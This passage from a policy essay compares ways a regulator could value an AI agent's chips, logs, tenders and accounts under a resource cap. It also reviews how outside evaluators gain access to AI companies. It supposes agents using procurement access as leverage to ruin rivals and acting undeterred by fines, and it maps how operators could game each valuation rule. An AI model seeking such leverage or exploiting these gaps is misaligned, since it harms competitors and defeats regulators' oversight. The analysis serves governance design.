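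An operator could also deliberately underreport within the tolerance. With a 20 percent allowance, it could report $10 million for holdings worth $12 million and never face a correction. If a cap copied the five-year exemption, an agent whose earnings matched its operator's forecasts for five years could then use the access without restriction.

Lateness is the more serious problem. An agent might use the tenders to drive a rival supplier out of business, and correcting line (c) a year later wouldn't bring the rival back. Underpaid tax is easier to put right, because the company can pay the rest later with interest and leave the government roughly where it should have been. The regulator would therefore have to rely on deterrence. If the agent gains $5 million and the regulator catches one case in four, the fine has to exceed $20 million, twice the whole cap. A large operator could pay that,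 but not a company that owned little except the agent. Nor would a fine deter an agent that acts on its own and doesn't care what happens to its operator.

### A margin for doubt

European banks already have to allow for bad estimates in advance. Under a 2016 EU regulation, a bank works out a price at which it is 90 percent confident it could sell the positions it carries at fair value. If that price is lower than the carried value, the bank subtracts the difference from its capital. Where there isn't enough market data, it may use expert judgement to reach the same level of confidence. A bank with less than €15 billion of such positions can instead deduct 0.1 percent of their total.

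A cap on an agent's resources needs a high estimate of their value, one that the true value probably doesn't exceed. Ordinary accounting lowers a valuation when there is doubt, but here doubt would raise it, so an operator would gain by providing better evidence.

The arithmetic is less simple than it looks. Suppose the regulator fixes the logs at $0.2 million and treats the true value of each other holding as equally likely to be anywhere between its low and high figures, independently of the rest. There are then at least three ways to apply 90 percent confidence:

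| Method | Total |
|---|---|
| Take a 90 percent figure for each holding and add them up | $10.8 million |
| Take one 90 percent figure for the total | $9.4 million |
| Start from the midpoints and add half of each holding's margin | $9.3 million |

Adding up the separate margins is too cautious, because the chips, the tenders and the account are unlikely to all be near the top of their ranges. The EU regulation allows for this by counting only half of several of the main adjustments, much as in the last row. In the example, the choice of whether to halve determines whether the agent can keep working. But halving makes sense only if the errors are independent, and they aren't if the operator skews every estimate in the same direction.

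The operator would also want to influence the ranges. If it could persuade the regulator that the tenders are worth between $0.6 million and $0.7 million, the margin would nearly disappear. A range based on forecast profits also doesn't account for what the tenders are worth to an agent that wants them as leverage, however much confidence the regulator demands.

Unlike a later correction, a margin applies before the agent can use what it holds. It does this by raising every agent's reported total to allow for uncertainty. If the holdings are worth their midpoint total of $7.8 million, a reported $9.4 million leaves the agent $0.6 million of room when it should have $2.2 million. That could stop an ordinary purchase of computing time.

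### An arbitrator who must pick a side

Courts often settle on a valuation between the two sides' figures, as the Tax Court did with Facebook's discount rate, and this rewards the side that starts with the more extreme figure. Final-offer arbitration prevents such compromises by having each side submit one figure and requiring the arbitrator to choose one of them unchanged. Major League Baseball has used it for players' salaries since 1974. The tax treaty between the United States and Canada uses it when the two governments can't agree on how to tax a company, but those proceedings are confidential, so they provide little public evidence.

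The economist Henry Farber worked out in 1980 how far this moderates the two sides. Say the operator submits L, the regulator submits H, and the arbitrator picks whichever is closer to a private estimate. The operator wins if that estimate is below the halfway point, (L + H) ÷ 2. A lower L is better for the operator if it wins but makes winning less likely. If both sides care about the expected result, their best offers satisfy

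H − L = 1 ÷ g

where g is the probability density of the arbitrator's estimate at the halfway point. If the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width w, then g is 1 ÷ w and the offers end up w apart, at the two ends of the range.

So how reasonable the offers are depends on how well informed the arbitrator is. With the logs fixed at $0.2 million, an arbitrator who might believe anything between $4.0 million and $11.5 million will receive those two figures as offers. If the arbitrator knows enough to narrow the range to between $7 million and $8.5 million, the offers will be those figures instead, and either would be a tolerable answer.

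A $10 million cap changes what each side offers, because the operator may care mainly about staying within it. The operator would then offer $10 million, the highest figure that complies, and the regulator would offer a dollar more. The arbitrator would in effect decide only whether the holdings exceed the cap, which it could have been asked directly. An operator that wanted room for further purchases would still offer less.

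In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's figure, and people hoped that the risk of losing outright would make the two sides settle. In laboratory negotiations that Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues published in 1992, disputes were at least as common under this rule as when the arbitrator could choose any figure. With an AI agent, somebody must also decide whether it may keep working during the hearing. If it keeps using the tenders, the ruling may come too late, and if the regulator suspends it, useful work stops before anyone knows which figure is right.

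### The highest of three figures

A regulator could ask for three valuations, based on comparable sales, replacement cost and expected income, and use the highest. An operator would then gain nothing by lowering its income forecast if replacement cost already gave a higher value.

Mortgage lenders do the reverse, usually taking the lower of the sale price and the appraisal when they compare a loan with the value of the house. Ding and Nakamura cite research finding that this practice biases appraisals. An appraisal above the price has no effect on the loan and one below it may stop the sale, so appraisers tend to report the price or slightly more. Under a highest-figure rule, an operator would likewise concentrate on lowering whichever figure was highest until it matched the next highest.

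The highest of several estimates is also too high on average, even if each estimate is right on average. If three independent estimates are each equally likely to fall anywhere within 50 percent of the true value, the highest averages 25 percent above it. A regulator could compensate by raising the cap by a quarter if all three methods were equally unreliable for every kind of holding.

A rule that takes the highest estimate can pick an unreasonable one. Using the HarperCollins book licence as a comparable valued the logs at $75 million. Counting that figure would bring the total to more than $86 million, and an agent that answers questions about parcels would have to stop because its chats were valued like published books. The regulator would need to rule out such figures, which would give it the discretion the operator had before. The rule adds almost nothing for the tenders, because only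 the income method gives a usable figure for them. It is therefore weakest for the holding an agent could most easily turn into lasting power.

### The example under each rule

The table applies each rule twice, once for each way of valuing the logs. "Stopped" means that the total exceeds $10 million.

| Rule for the other three holdings | Logs at $0.2 million | Logs at $8 million |
|---|---|---|
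| Operator's low figures, no check | $4.0 million, allowed | $11.8 million, stopped |
| Assigned valuer who picks the midpoints | $7.8 million, allowed | $15.6 million, stopped |
| Low figures, with the tenders corrected later | $6.4 million, allowed | $14.2 million, stopped |
| One 90 percent margin on the total | $9.4 million, allowed | $17.2 million, stopped |
| Final-offer arbitration between the extremes | $4.0 million or $11.5 million, depending on the arbitrator | $11.8 million or $19.3 million, stopped |
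| Highest figures | $11.5 million, stopped | $19.3 million, stopped |

Line (b) determines the result under the first four rules, and under arbitration whenever the arbitrator would have sided with the operator. Only the highest-figure rule stops the agent regardless of line (b), and that rule would yield the $8 million figure on its own.

One sentence in the rules on how to count by-product data could therefore have more effect than heavy spending by a regulator on independent valuers and confidence levels. This is partly specific to this example, where the range for the logs is wider than the ranges for the chips, the tenders and the account combined. For a different agent, the item that matters most might be its access or its followers.

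### Who could look inside

All these checks need someone outside the operator who can see what the agent holds. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had little such access to AI companies. The nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

In October Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies made these arrangements to assess safety, not to value resources, but the arrangements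 are still the best recent evidence of what an AI company will let an outsider see.

The way AI evaluators are paid comes fairly close to the Gujarat reform, but the way they are selected does not. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own its shares, METR is funded by donations (though AI companies also give it access and free use of their models), and Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI. A polluting plant in the Gujarat experiment had to accept whichever auditor it drew, whereas under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the individual assessors and decides whether to grant any further access they ask for.

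Confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle for a valuer than for a safety assessor. Anthropic gives compute, which is line (a), as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and report that evidence was missing. A cap could work without full public disclosure if the regulator saw everything. Transluce's pilot already has a similar arrangement, in which its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

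Critics think OpenAI gives outside assessors too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Messages and conversations matter for a value cap because they are where an inspector would notice influence, such as an official who always takes the agent's calls.

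These pilots also take a lot of staff time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside one company for four months. No regulator could do that for every supplier that runs an agent.

An outside inspector with the right to question all the companies involved could draw up most of an inventory without working inside any of them. The agent in the example works for a supplier, not an AI developer, and other companies keep records of most of what it holds. The cloud provider can confirm the 200 chips, the social media platform can report how many followers saw each post, and the buyer can list who has a login to its tenders. The cloud provider has some reason to protect a good customer, but the buyer has a strong reason to want unauthorised readers found. However, the buyer can only list the logins it knows about, so it would miss access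 gained through a password that one of its staff shared two years ago.
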